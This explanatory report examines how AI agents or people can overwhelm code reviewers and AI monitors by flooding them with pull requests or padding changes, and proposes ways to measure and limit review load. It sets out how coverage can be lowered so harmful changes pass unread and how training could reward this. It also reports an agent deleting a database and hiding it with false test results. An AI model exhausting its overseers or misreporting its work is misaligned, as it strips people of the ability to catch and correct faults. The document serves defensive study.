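# When an AI system floods its reviewers with volume and complexity

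## How too much work defeats a reviewer

When an AI system writes software, drafts plans or prepares decisions, the organisation that runs it usually wants somebody to check the work before it takes effect. The check catches ordinary mistakes and guards against an AI system that pursues aims its operators did not intend or that an outsider has hijacked. But an AI system can work around the clock and produce more than a reviewer has time to read, so some of the work takes effect without a proper check. This can happen by accident, but an AI system or a person that causes it on purpose is attacking the reviewer, much as someone might attack a website by flooding it with traffic.

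In this example, a small software company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes changes to the company's program with little supervision. The agent, called the proposer, submits each change as a pull request, a proposed edit to the shared code that shows the changed lines (the diff). A second AI system, the monitor, reads each pull request first and comments on any problems. One engineer then reads it and decides whether to merge it. The monitor and the engineer are both reviewers, and each has a review budget, which is the time, money or computation available for checking in a given period. The engineer's budget is eight hours a day, a generous assumption because it leaves her no time for other work.

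The monitor's budget is also limited, though this is easier to forget. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces a commercial AI reviewer, gives an average price of $15–25 per review. The price rises with the size and complexity of the pull request, and customers can set a monthly spending cap. At $20 a review, a cap of $10,000 pays for 500 reviews a month, or about 24 each working day.

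### When a reviewer can keep up

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, writes the condition for proper review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of proposals that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that each needs for a check of the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available at that depth. The product V × L is the review load. Dividing the budget by the load gives the coverage ratio, C/(VL). When the ratio falls below 1, either some proposals go unchecked or each gets a lighter check than it needs.

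If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the engineer's eight hours cover 24 pull requests. There are several ways to exceed that.

| The agent's day | Pull requests (V) | Minutes each (L) | Review load | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within budget | 24 | 20 | 8 hours | 100% |
| Flooding | 96 | 20 | 32 hours | 25% |
| Complexity inflation | 24 | 80 | 32 hours | 25% |
| Some of both | 48 | 40 | 32 hours | 25% |

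Flooding means submitting more proposals than the reviewers can properly check, which raises V. Complexity inflation means making each change longer or harder to check than its purpose requires, most simply by padding it, which raises L. A mix of the two may be the hardest to notice, because neither number looks alarming alone. For example, an agent might double its output while its changes take twice as long to read, reducing coverage to a quarter of what it was.

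Limiting one factor leaves the other free to grow. If the company caps the agent at 24 pull requests a day, the agent can stay within the cap and still submit pull requests so large that each takes 80 minutes to check. If the company caps size instead, the same work can arrive as 96 small pull requests. Naito expects this substitution even from people who aren't trying to evade the limit. A limit on the number of patent filings gives applicants who draft with AI a strong reason to add claims and pages to each filing, and a limit on length gives them reason to write more densely. Patent practice offers some support for this, since specifications have lengthened for two decades where offices charge by the claim but effectively not by the page, though other causes may have contributed.

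Low coverage also distorts the company's view of how many faults get through. Suppose that one pull request in twenty contains a fault and that a proper check catches four faults in five. With 24 pull requests a day, the engineer catches an average of 0.96 faults a day and misses 0.24. With 96, if she checks 24 properly and lets the rest through, she still catches 0.96 but misses 3.84, sixteen times as many as before. In Naito's notation, the number of missed errors is Vp(1−d), where V is the number of proposals, p is the chance that a proposal contains an error and d is the chance that review detects it. Institutions see and react to only the Vpd errors that review catches.

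The engineer misses more faults in total under flooding than under inflation because there are more pull requests with faults in them. But the two are equally useful to a proposer that wants to get one particular harmful change through. If the engineer reads a random 25% of the material, that change has a 75% chance of going unread in either case.

The inequality is hard to dispute as bookkeeping, but it is harder to put numbers on, and Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. L includes more than reading. A reviewer must first work out what kind of claim or change she is looking at, then judge it, then respond, for instance with a reasoned rejection, so even a worthless proposal takes time. Fatigue and overload can also lower C. How quickly reviewers start to miss faults as the load rises has to be measured.

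### Denial of service, by volume and by difficulty

In computer security, using up a system's capacity so that it can no longer do its job is called denial of service. The glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers delays to time-critical operations as well as outright blockage, whether those operations are measured in milliseconds or hours. A review queue that holds up an urgent repair for a day would fit the definition.

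In the familiar kind of denial-of-service attack, someone sends a server more requests than it can process, and it stops answering. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) describes a kind that needs far less traffic, because the attacker picks inputs that take the victim an unusual amount of work to process. The main target was the hash table, a common way of storing data so that a program can find any item quickly. The program spreads items over many buckets, and each bucket normally holds only a few. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program has to search one long list each time it adds another, and the work of storing n items grows with n² instead of the usual n.

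One of the programs Crosby and Wallach attacked was Bro, an intrusion detection system that inspects network traffic for signs of an attack. On the test machine, Bro normally handled about 1,200 packets a second, but under the attack it handled only 24. In live tests, an attack stream of 16 kilobits a second, slower than a dial-up modem, made Bro miss up to 71% of the packets it should have inspected. A flood of ordinary packets could also overload Bro, but it would need about 400 kilobits a second, 25 times the bandwidth of the attack. Crosby and Wallach note that overloading Bro this way would be an excellent first step for an intruder who wanted to hide another attack.

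Reviewers can likewise be overwhelmed by too many requests (flooding) or by requests that each take a lot of work to process (complexity inflation). A company that only counts pull requests will notice flooding but may miss complexity inflation. The work of checking can also grow faster than the length of the proposal. Naito gives the example of a patent examiner who compares each claim with each cited reference, so the work grows with the number of claims multiplied by the number of references. Similarly, when parts of a program affect one another, a reviewer has 45 pairs to consider for ten parts and 190 for twenty.

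*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) applies a standard list of security threats to human oversight. Under denial of service, it covers attackers who swamp or crash the computers and networks that overseers use to watch an AI system and intervene in it. Oversight also becomes unavailable when pull requests fill the overseers' working day. Looking for malicious network traffic would not help much against this, because every pull request comes from an authorised proposer through the proper channel.

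Overload is harder to detect in a reviewer than in a server. A server's operators can count the requests it drops, but an engineer with too many pull requests can read faster and approve them all. The people running the review process can't tell from the log of approvals how carefully she read each one.

### What happens to unfinished checks

Faced with 96 pull requests a day that need 20 minutes each, the engineer can skim them all at five minutes each, sample by checking 24 properly and leaving 72 unread, or let the work queue. If she lets it queue, the backlog grows by 24 hours of work every day and reaches 15 working days by the end of a five-day week. Naito proves more generally that the backlog grows without bound if the work admitted to review exceeds capacity on average.

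A reviewer can also time out, which means stopping a check at a set limit of time or money. Automated monitors usually fail this way. At $20 per review and 96 pull requests a day, the monitor reaches the $10,000 cap on the sixth working day of the month. It reaches the cap sooner if the pull requests are longer and each review costs more.

A system can shift from one of these responses to another. Under Crosby and Wallach's attack, Bro first fell behind as its queue filled. The operating system then began discarding packets, and Bro missed nearly all incoming traffic until it caught up and the cycle began again. An average drop rate does not show that these losses were concentrated in one part of each cycle.

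The designer of a review process has to decide what happens to a proposal that nobody has finished checking. A process that fails open lets the proposal through, while one that fails closed holds it back. The terms come from security engineering. *CWE-636*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as falling back, after an error, to a less secure state than the alternatives. In one of its examples, the error is caused by overload. A network switch normally sends each message only to the machine that should receive it, but when the table it uses for this overflows, it may start broadcasting messages to every machine, including an eavesdropper's. MITRE traces the weakness to designers who want to keep the product working and limit administration and support costs.

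In the example company, a rule that merges any pull request after 24 hours without an objection fails open, which lets faults through. Sampling also fails open if the unread 72 are merged anyway, as does skimming, although in that case the record will show that a review took place. A queue fails closed as long as nobody releases proposals from it early. It then stops useful changes along with harmful ones, which is denial of service in the original sense.

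A time-out can be harmless if there is a safe fallback. Crosby and Wallach describe a program that stores the answers to internet address lookups and stops searching its store after 100 entries. It then treats the answer as missing and can fetch it again, so stopping early takes some extra time but doesn't reduce accuracy. A monitor that abandons a long diff halfway and reports that it found no problems has no such fallback. This is also why the merge rules matter. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, Code Review neither approves nor blocks a pull request. If its review never ran, other rules at the company using it determine whether the change goes in.

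### Why checking falls behind

Writing a proposal used to take enough effort to keep V down. GitHub, which hosts a large share of open-source software, published *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* in February 2026. The article describes how contributors to older projects had to learn a project's customs, format a change correctly and explain why it mattered. This effort kept some good people out, but it also meant that most contributions came from people who had engaged with the project. AI tools can now generate a pull request in seconds, and the effort of reviewing one has not dropped to match. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports after AI-generated reports multiplied, each taking hours to validate. GitHub adds that most contributors act in good faith, but that their submissions can still overwhelm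 maintainers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes this imbalance at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs. If each reviewer spent the same hours reviewing and each pull request needed the same time, coverage fell by about half. There was little sign that AI-written changes had become quicker to check. Allowing for size, they took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, though some of that time was spent waiting, so it is only a rough guide to L. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

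An obvious answer is to let AI do the checking as well. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost and higher throughput, and that a human who must review every change will end up performing a formality under time pressure. Instead, an independent AI monitor would review the code, and people would step in only when the monitor was uncertain or the change crossed a set risk threshold. This would certainly raise capacity, but V × L ≤ C would then apply to both the monitor and the engineer, because each can review only so much. If the coding agent submits 960 pull requests a day and the monitor refers one in ten to the engineer, she is back to 96 a day and a coverage ratio of 25%.

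Early evidence suggests that adding AI reviewers to a team has not yet reduced human reviewers' work much. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, maintainers went through about 14% more comments per pull request and handled 10% more pull requests. Human-written pull requests rose substantially in the first month, so part of the reason may be that contributors responded to the tool by submitting more work. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers credited AI review with improving quality and speed, but those who used it were no less likely than those who didn't to report difficulty keeping up. This could be because the most overloaded teams adopt the tools first.

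Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito shows that a load growing by a fixed percentage each year must eventually overtake a capacity growing by a fixed amount. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity does not otherwise grow, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by 2.6 years. The result depends on the load continuing to compound, which is most plausible where anyone may submit, as at a patent office or an open-source project. It also excludes work that a mechanical test can verify. The company in the example is better placed on both counts, because it can reduce its own agent's output and use automated tests for part of the checking.

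## Who has warned of it, and whether AI systems do it

Several groups have warned about overloaded reviewers since 2023. Some describe attackers who overload reviewers on purpose, and others describe agents that overload them just by producing a lot of work. Anyone deciding how much to spend on defences needs to know which of these has happened, and whether an AI system has ever overloaded its reviewers deliberately.

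### What the warnings describe

The most direct warning comes from OWASP, an open-source community that publishes security guidance. Its *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* lists 17 threats to AI agents and the organisations that use them. The tenth, T10, is called Overwhelming Human in the Loop. A human in the loop is a person who has to approve or correct what an AI system does. In T10, attackers send the overseers of a group of agents so many requests for intervention that the overseers tire, look at each request less closely and approve in a hurry. OWASP expects this wherever the number of agents can grow faster than the number of people checking them.

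OWASP gives three short scenarios for T10, and only one depends on volume. In it, attackers combine too many tasks with complex decisions and artificial time pressure. The excess tasks raise V, the number of proposals, and the complex decisions raise L, the time each proposal needs. The false deadlines cut the time the reviewer is willing to spend. All three lower the coverage ratio. In another scenario, an attacker tampers with the screen people use to oversee the agents to hide critical information. In the remaining one, an attacker introduces small inconsistencies until reviewers no longer know what to trust.

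In all three scenarios, an attacker acts through the agents. OWASP lists agents that adopt harmful strategies of their own, without malicious input, as a separate threat, T7 (Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors), which it describes as being at an early stage. An AI system that floods its reviewers for its own ends would fall between T7 and T10, and neither threat's scenarios include it.

T10 also covers only human reviewers, and the matching threats to AI monitors appear elsewhere in the catalogue. Under Resource Overload, OWASP describes inputs that force an AI security system into resource-intensive analysis, so that it falls behind on real threats. It also describes requests that use up an agent's quota of paid calls. The monthly spending cap on the example company's monitor is a quota of this sort. In another entry, an attacker keeps security agents busy with a stream of high-priority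 tasks.

On 10 December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from over 100 contributors. None of its ten titles is about overload. The nearest is ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Sotiropoulos (2026), the list's co-lead, illustrates it with a fraudulent payment in the slides *Agentic Security*. An attacker plants a false entry in an AI assistant's memory, which corrupts its check of the policy requirements for a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance operator that the payment is safe because it has verified those requirements, and the operator approves it.

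This attack needs only one request, and it could work on an operator who has plenty of time. Extra time would help her only if she used it to check the policy requirements herself instead of trusting the assistant. ASI09 is therefore a warning about trust, and an organisation that has dealt with it may still have far too much for its reviewers to read. The two problems make each other worse, because a reviewer with a full queue has more reason to accept a claim that the checking is already done. Sotiropoulos includes the scaling of human oversight among the new risks that agents bring, though it has no entry of its own.

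The threat model by Ditz and colleagues, most of whom work at Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, treats denial of service only as an attack on the overseers' computers and networks, not on their attention. Attacks on attention would fit the framework, because one of its four requirements for effective oversight is self-control, meaning the overseer's command of her own actions, and Ditz and colleagues mention that fatigue can impair it. But the threats to self-control they analyze are stolen credentials and coercion.

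They include the AI system itself among the attackers more readily than OWASP's T10 does. In one of their cases, an AI agent uses its tools to obtain an overseer's login and then acts in her place. In another, an agent hides forbidden operations by altering the logs. They don't consider an agent that exhausts its overseers. They also work from an abstract model of oversight and leave practitioners to estimate how easy each attack is and how much damage it could do, so their list doesn't show how likely an attack is.

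Tag and colleagues had proposed the broader idea of "denial of decision" in 2023, meaning attacks that exhaust both the people and the computers in a team that makes decisions together.

The most recent of these warnings is *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government on behalf of Gradient Institute, a research organisation. They use "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, which requires no attacker. Reviewers over-trust the output and stop forming their own understanding of the task. Repeated approval requests tire them until they approve by reflex. Some disengage, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. If they do lose those skills, reducing the agents' output to its earlier level would not immediately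 restore the quality of review.

Reid and colleagues add that saturation can begin long before any failure gets through, so a clean record is poor evidence that reviewers are keeping up. They treat complexity as a related problem, "oversight illegibility". When several agents share a job, each agent's log may be readable while the reasoning behind a decision is scattered across many logs and handoffs, and the reviewer has to piece it together. This raises L even if no agent has padded anything.

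### What the warnings recommend

Most of the recommended controls act on one of the quantities in V × L ≤ C, where C is the reviewer time available.

| Control | Recommended by | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how often agents may send notifications and approval requests | OWASP | Lowers V |
| Set a maximum load per reviewer, and slow or pause agents above it | Reid and colleagues | Keeps V × L within C |
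| Approve low-risk work automatically | Both | Lowers V for human reviewers |
| Give reviewers AI-written explanations of decisions | OWASP | Lowers L |
| Give reviewers tools to search and summarise agents' logs | Reid and colleagues | Lowers L |
| Balance work across reviewers | OWASP | Uses C more evenly |
| Insert known faults and count how many reviewers catch | Reid and colleagues | Measures whether review still works |

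OWASP gives no figures for its frequency limits. Reid and colleagues don't either, but they specify what the system must do when the load exceeds the limit: introduce delays, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Their recommendation is stronger, because a limit does little if nothing happens when agents exceed it. However, it assumes that one organisation controls all the agents. An open-source project can't pause its contributors' agents the way the example company can pause its own coding agent.

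The engineer receives 96 pull requests a day and has time to check 24, so automatic approval lets them keep up only if at least three in four are classed as low-risk. Whatever sorts the pull requests by risk would then be acting as the reviewer for most of the agent's work.

AI-written explanations could make a reviewer faster, but ASI09 is partly a warning about them. Sotiropoulos lists fake explainability among the ways to get a reviewer to approve something unsafe. If the coding agent explains its own pull request, the engineer may end up judging the explanation instead of the code. An explanation from an independent monitor would be safer, provided the monitor has read the code and isn't repeating the agent's account.

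Some of OWASP's other advice adds to reviewers' load. To guard against tool misuse, it recommends that a person verify AI-generated code before it runs with elevated privileges, and that users explicitly approve financial, medical and administrative actions. If the coding agent needs ten such approvals for each pull request and each takes the engineer a minute, then at 24 pull requests a day the approvals add four hours of work and lower her coverage ratio from 100% to 67%. OWASP partly concedes this, noting that a second check on AI-generated information, its defence against errors that spread from agent to agent, will run into the same limits as T10. A company that adopted the whole catalogue without first working out its review budget could overwhelm its reviewers even without an attacker.

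To defend against denial of service, Ditz and colleagues suggest limiting what any one user can do, whether a person or a bot. The same limit can be applied to review, whereas filtering out malicious network traffic, another defence, does little against authorised pull requests.

Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back what it has done. Without that authority, reviewers can approve work but have no real way to intervene. Reid and colleagues would also reserve some decisions for people, so that their skills don't fade. This takes time that an overloaded team doesn't have, and such a team would probably drop this practice first.

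### Overload that nobody intended

The warnings mix three claims that need separate evidence. There is good evidence that volume overwhelms reviewers, whether or not anyone intends it, adequate evidence that people flood reviewers on purpose, and indirect evidence that AI systems do.

Much of the recent evidence on volume comes from people who handle security reports, which tell a software project that its program has a flaw an attacker could use. A maintainer has to check each report before acting on it. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, published in May 2026, collects accounts from Linux, GitHub and curl.

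Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed duplicate reports from different people who find the same flaws with the same AI tools. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. If ten people find the same real flaw and each report it, the maintainers have to read far enough into each report to recognize that nine are duplicates.

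Jarom Brown, a security engineer at GitHub, described a flood of reports that fail to show any real security impact. Some describe theoretical attacks that fail when examined, while others concern categories of problem that GitHub has publicly said it doesn't accept. GitHub now asks for a working proof with each report. Brown also asked people to be concise, because reports padded out by AI slow down the sorting. This padding is complexity inflation, probably by people who think a longer report looks more thorough. Brown said some other organisations have shut down their reporting programmes.

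The curl project's experience is the most useful of the three because its problem changed. After it stopped paying rewards, curl also left HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, but it returned a month later because GitHub and email had worked less well than expected. By April, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had written that junk was no longer a problem. Reports were better and more frequent than before, and the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities had passed its 2024 level, from before the AI surge. Ending the rewards may have caused the improvement, but AI tools were also getting better at the time, and one project's history isn't enough to separate the two effects.

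Stenberg expects the better reports to make the overload worse. A maintainer can forget a junk report once she has rejected it, but a valid one leaves her with a flaw to fix. Filtering out bad submissions therefore won't always reduce the work to what reviewers can handle, since the proposals that deserve attention can be too many on their own.

Overload can also drive away the people who submit the most valuable reports. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, said organisations were taking far longer to act on legitimate reports, and that he couldn't see himself continuing to send high-quality work to some programmes. If researchers like him stop, the average report will get worse and reviewers will need more time to find each real flaw.

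Most of these accounts come from people doing the work. Help Net Security gives no figures for the hours lost or for the flaws left unfixed because nobody read the report. An unread security report leaves the software as it was, unlike a pull request merged without review, so the floods show delay and exhaustion more clearly than they show bad changes being accepted. The firm described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* is closer to that danger, since people reviewed a smaller share of its pull requests as the number tripled. Apache DataFusion, an open-source database project, has also had a surge of pull requests. Together, these cases are strong evidence that volume alone can defeat review, though they don't show how much damage follows.

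### People who flood on purpose

In September 2015, the Italian Senate was debating a constitutional reform that would reduce its own powers. Roberto Calderoli, an opposition senator from the Northern League, used software to generate amendments by making small changes to wording. The press reported at the time that he had produced about 82 million. Reading them at one a second without stopping would take more than two and a half years.

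The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, rejected them in bulk without examining each one, arguing that doing so would have blocked the Senate's work indefinitely. The Senate approved the reform in October.

This flood was deliberate, and it took one person and some simple software. But Calderoli was trying to stop the reform, and nobody thought he wanted all 82 million amendments adopted. An amendment has no effect until the chamber adopts it, so the flood could cause delay but couldn't make an unread amendment law. The case is good evidence that people will use volume to obstruct a process, but weak evidence that volume gets harmful proposals approved.

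Grasso's remedy worked partly because the amendments had one author, a common method and an obvious purpose, which made them easy to recognise as a group. He also had the authority to refuse them and was willing to lose any serious amendment among them. The example company would find this harder because it wants most of what its agent produces, and because a language model can write a thousand pull requests that look quite different from one another.

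### Whether AI systems have done it

There is much less evidence that AI systems flood reviewers in order to get something past them. The warnings include no documented case in their discussions of overload. OWASP's scenarios for T10 are hypothetical, and each has an attacker behind it. Reid and colleagues attribute saturation to the agents' throughput, an explanation that doesn't require intent. Ditz and colleagues worry about AI agents that steal credentials and alter logs.

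OWASP describes incidents in which agents misled the people relying on them. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. Sotiropoulos presents this as an example of a rogue agent and quotes Replit's chief executive, who said that the agent "hid it and lied about it". *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* attributes the same incident to more ordinary causes, including poor separation between the test system and the live one. Both explanations could be right. The incident suggests that an AI system can mislead its overseers about its work, but the agent didn't overload anybody, and despite the publicity it is still unclear whether it misled them on purpose.

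The lack of a published case is only weak evidence that no AI system has deliberately flooded its reviewers. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that has already become public, and that companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about subtler failures they find internally. A successful flood would be subtle in this way, because it would leave a log full of ordinary approvals and an agent that looked productive. Someone who already thought deliberate flooding plausible should therefore become only slightly less confident when they learn that the main warnings don't cite a case, though none of this is evidence that hidden cases exist.

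Some of the defences don't depend on whether the agent overloads its reviewers on purpose. If 72 of 96 pull requests are merged unread, the company needs to fix that either way. Intent matters more for what the unread work contains. When the work is honest, overloaded reviewers miss ordinary mistakes, some of which tests or users will later expose. An agent that overloads reviewers on purpose can choose the fault, and would have reason to choose one that stays hidden.

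### How training could produce it without a plan

An AI system could also learn to overload reviewers without planning to. Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, an evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the score is the evaluator's approval and the evaluator has little time, training rewards whatever the evaluator approves in that time.

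Suppose an evaluator has 20 minutes per proposal. Some proposals take 20 minutes to check and others take 80, and she finishes one in four of the long ones. When she finishes a check, she catches four out of five faults and never rejects correct work. The chance of approval depends on what she does with the checks she can't finish.

| Proposal | Approved, if unfinished checks pass | Approved, if unfinished checks fail |
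|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 100% | 100% |
| Short and faulty | 20% | 20% |
| Long and correct | 100% | 25% |
| Long and faulty | 80% | 5% |

If unfinished checks pass, a faulty proposal is four times as likely to be approved when it is long. Training would then favour length even if nothing in the model represents the evaluator. When half the model's proposals are faulty, making them long raises the average approval rate from 60% to 90%, but when one in twenty is faulty, the rate rises only from 96% to 99%. The pressure towards length is therefore greatest on tasks the model can't yet do well, where careful review matters most.

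If reviewers reject any proposal they can't finish checking, training favors short proposals instead. With half the proposals faulty, short ones are still approved 60% of the time and long ones only 15%, so the model would learn to keep its work easy to check. Real evaluators are less consistent than this, and many will form an impression from the part they have read. But whether reviewers approve or reject by default when a check is unfinished affects what a model learns as well as which proposals get through.

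Flooding requires a different kind of reward, one that grows with the amount submitted. If an evaluator scores each answer separately and has a fixed time for each, the model gains nothing by submitting more. It would gain if it were scored on the number of pull requests merged in a day. In the example company, the engineer merges about 23 of 24 pull requests when she checks them all. If the agent submits 96 and she merges the ones she hasn't read, about 95 go in. An agent trained on that total would learn to submit more pull requests, whether they were good or bad.

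The same reasoning applies to AI evaluators. Reid and colleagues warn that training a model against an AI grader's scores creates pressure to exploit the grader's weaknesses. They say this compounds the problem that a grader may make the same mistakes as the system it grades or agree with it too readily.

The best-known attempt to observe the effect in people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training a model on people's judgements. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, or each program written to solve a set problem, and compared those judgements with the correct ones. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong work rose by about 24 percentage points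 on the questions and 18 on the programs.

Other researchers later examined the study's published code and argued that bugs in the training set-up could explain much of the result. They corrected one of the experiments, ran it again and did not find the effect. The study's headline numbers are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, and the models it used were far less capable than current ones. It also measured how well people judged single answers, so it is relevant to complexity inflation but not to flooding. The argument from incentives doesn't depend on this study, but the size of the effect in realistic training remains uncertain.

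Reid and colleagues recommend keeping safety monitors' scores out of any reward used to train the agents, so that the agents have no incentive to evade the monitors. The example company would come close to breaking this rule if it trained its coding agent on which pull requests the engineer had merged, because it relies on those same approvals to catch the agent's faults.

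## Measuring how much reviewers can check

So far we have assumed that the example company's engineer needs 20 minutes for a proper check and catches four faults in five. A company with a real review process has to measure what share of faults its reviewers catch, how long a proper check takes them, and how the share changes with the size of each proposal and the number they handle in a day. If the share holds steady up to some load and then drops, the company should set its working limit below that load.

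### How to find the limit

The company starts by recording the size of each pull request and the minutes a reviewer actively spends on it. The time from submission to merging is easier to collect, but it includes waiting, and a short time can mean either an easy change or a careless approval. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's, which was not the case at the firm in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. The agents' pull requests in the open-source projects may have been narrower in scope, but they would also have merged faster if reviewers had approved them without reading them.

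Next, the company inserts known errors, called seeded errors, into real pull requests and counts how many the reviewers catch. It should place them at random across small and large changes, busy and quiet days, and early and late files. Software removes each error before the change merges, whether or not anyone caught it. The engineer should know that the company does this, but not where the errors are.

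Reviewers' measured performance depends heavily on which faults are used to test them. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five AI models on 100 small changes with artificial faults and on 50 real pull requests. The best model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, was 0.847 on the artificial faults and 0.066 on the real ones. The true gap is probably smaller, because the real set counted any line that a bug fix had changed as the location of a fault, and some of those lines may have been harmless. On an independent set of 50 real pull requests with human-checked answers, the same model scored 0.364. That is still less than half its score on artificial faults, so a company that seeds only textbook mistakes will think its reviewers are much better than they are.

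A company can draw better test cases from its own history. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced bugs that people had found and fixed back to the pull requests that introduced them. They judged that 37 of a random sample of 40 were real defects that a reviewer could have detected. The company can give its AI monitor such a pull request exactly as it first appeared. An engineer may remember the original, so the company would test her with the same kind of mistake in new code. These tests leave out faults that nobody has found. If an agent chose a fault because it was hard to see, reviewers would probably catch it less often than the tests suggest.

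Seeding also makes errors more common, which can make reviewers look better than they are. Naito cites evidence that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. Seeding fewer errors makes the test more realistic, but collecting enough of them takes longer.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company seeds two errors a day and varies the engineer's load until she has seen 40 errors at each of six levels, which takes 24 weeks. The last column assumes, as before, that one pull request in twenty contains a real fault.

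| Pull requests a day | Minutes on each | Seeded errors caught, out of 40 | Share caught | Real faults caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 33 | 83% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 22 | 32 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 20 | 21 | 31 | 78% | 0.78 |
| 24 | 20 | 24 | 60% | 0.72 |
| 32 | 15 | 15 | 38% | 0.60 |
| 48 | 10 | 8 | 20% | 0.48 |

Going by time alone, the engineer can review 24 pull requests a day. At that load she still spends 20 minutes on each, so her review times don't reveal that she catches only 60% of the seeded errors, perhaps because she can't concentrate for eight hours. Above 20 a day she also catches fewer real faults in total, even though more of them reach her, so sending a reviewer more work can make a system less safe.

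The company shouldn't read too much into any one row. With 40 errors, the 78% could easily be 13 points too high or too low. The fall to 60% might be chance, but the fall to 38% at 32 a day is too large to be. The sharp drop therefore begins somewhere between 20 and 32 a day, and a cautious company would set the limit at 16. To have a four-in-five chance of confirming a drop from 80% to 60%, it would need about 80 seeded errors at each level.

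With a limit of 16, the flood of 96 pull requests a day leaves a coverage ratio of 17%, not 25%.

The company then keeps the load at 16 changes a day and varies their size. Suppose the engineer catches 84% of seeded errors in changes of under 200 lines, 80% between 200 and 400 lines, and 47% between 400 and 800. A limit of 400 lines looks reasonable, but 16 changes of almost 400 lines each could still be too much for one day. The company has to test that combination because a proposer can reach both limits at once.

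### What happens when people have less time

Some of the best evidence that time matters comes from patent examiners. When the US patent office promotes an examiner, it allots fewer hours to each application. Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions as a natural experiment, because they change an examiner's time much as an experimenter would. According to Naito's summary, promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

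This is more convincing than a comparison of busy examiners with less busy ones, because it follows the same people as their time shrinks. A promoted examiner also has more experience, which ought to improve her work. Promotion could also make her more willing to trust her first impression, or change her in other ways, but less time is the simplest explanation. A software company can't use the experiment to find its own bend, because hours on a patent application don't convert into minutes on a pull request.

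For code, the best-known rule is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. It comes from SmartBear, which based it on reviews at Cisco in the mid-2000s. SmartBear has a commercial interest because it sells code-review software. It also counted the defects that reviewers reported per line without knowing how many existed. A low count per line in a large change could mean that the reviewer was tired or that the change had fewer defects per line. Seeding the code with a known number of errors avoids this problem.

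*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests that each changed more than one file. Each additional file reduced the odds that a given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a 20-file change are about a quarter of the odds for a file in a 5-file change.

Fewer comments per file don't necessarily mean more missed bugs. Rahman and colleagues also checked whether each file was later part of a bug fix, and files with more comments were no less likely to need one. The risk of a later fix was lowest in changes of around ten files and higher in both very small and very large ones, possibly because a very small change gives the reviewer too little context. Later fixes are a rough measure of missed bugs, because even among files listed first, 56.7% were later part of a fix, and many of those problems must have been impossible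 for a reviewer to see at the time. The study supports caution about very large changes, but not a rule that smaller is always better.

Rahman and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file of a change than in the last, and spent less time on later files. Most review tools list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how carefully reviewers read it. In a long pull request, the detection rate near the end may be much lower than the average, so the seeded errors need to be in random positions.

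### Why flat merge and revert rates say little

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the number each reviewer handled also doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

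One would expect this if reviewers were already near the limit of what they could examine closely. It isn't proof, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have no comments. But pull requests that did receive review comments also took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times recovered because more pull requests went through without review comments.

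Despite all this, the usual signs of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

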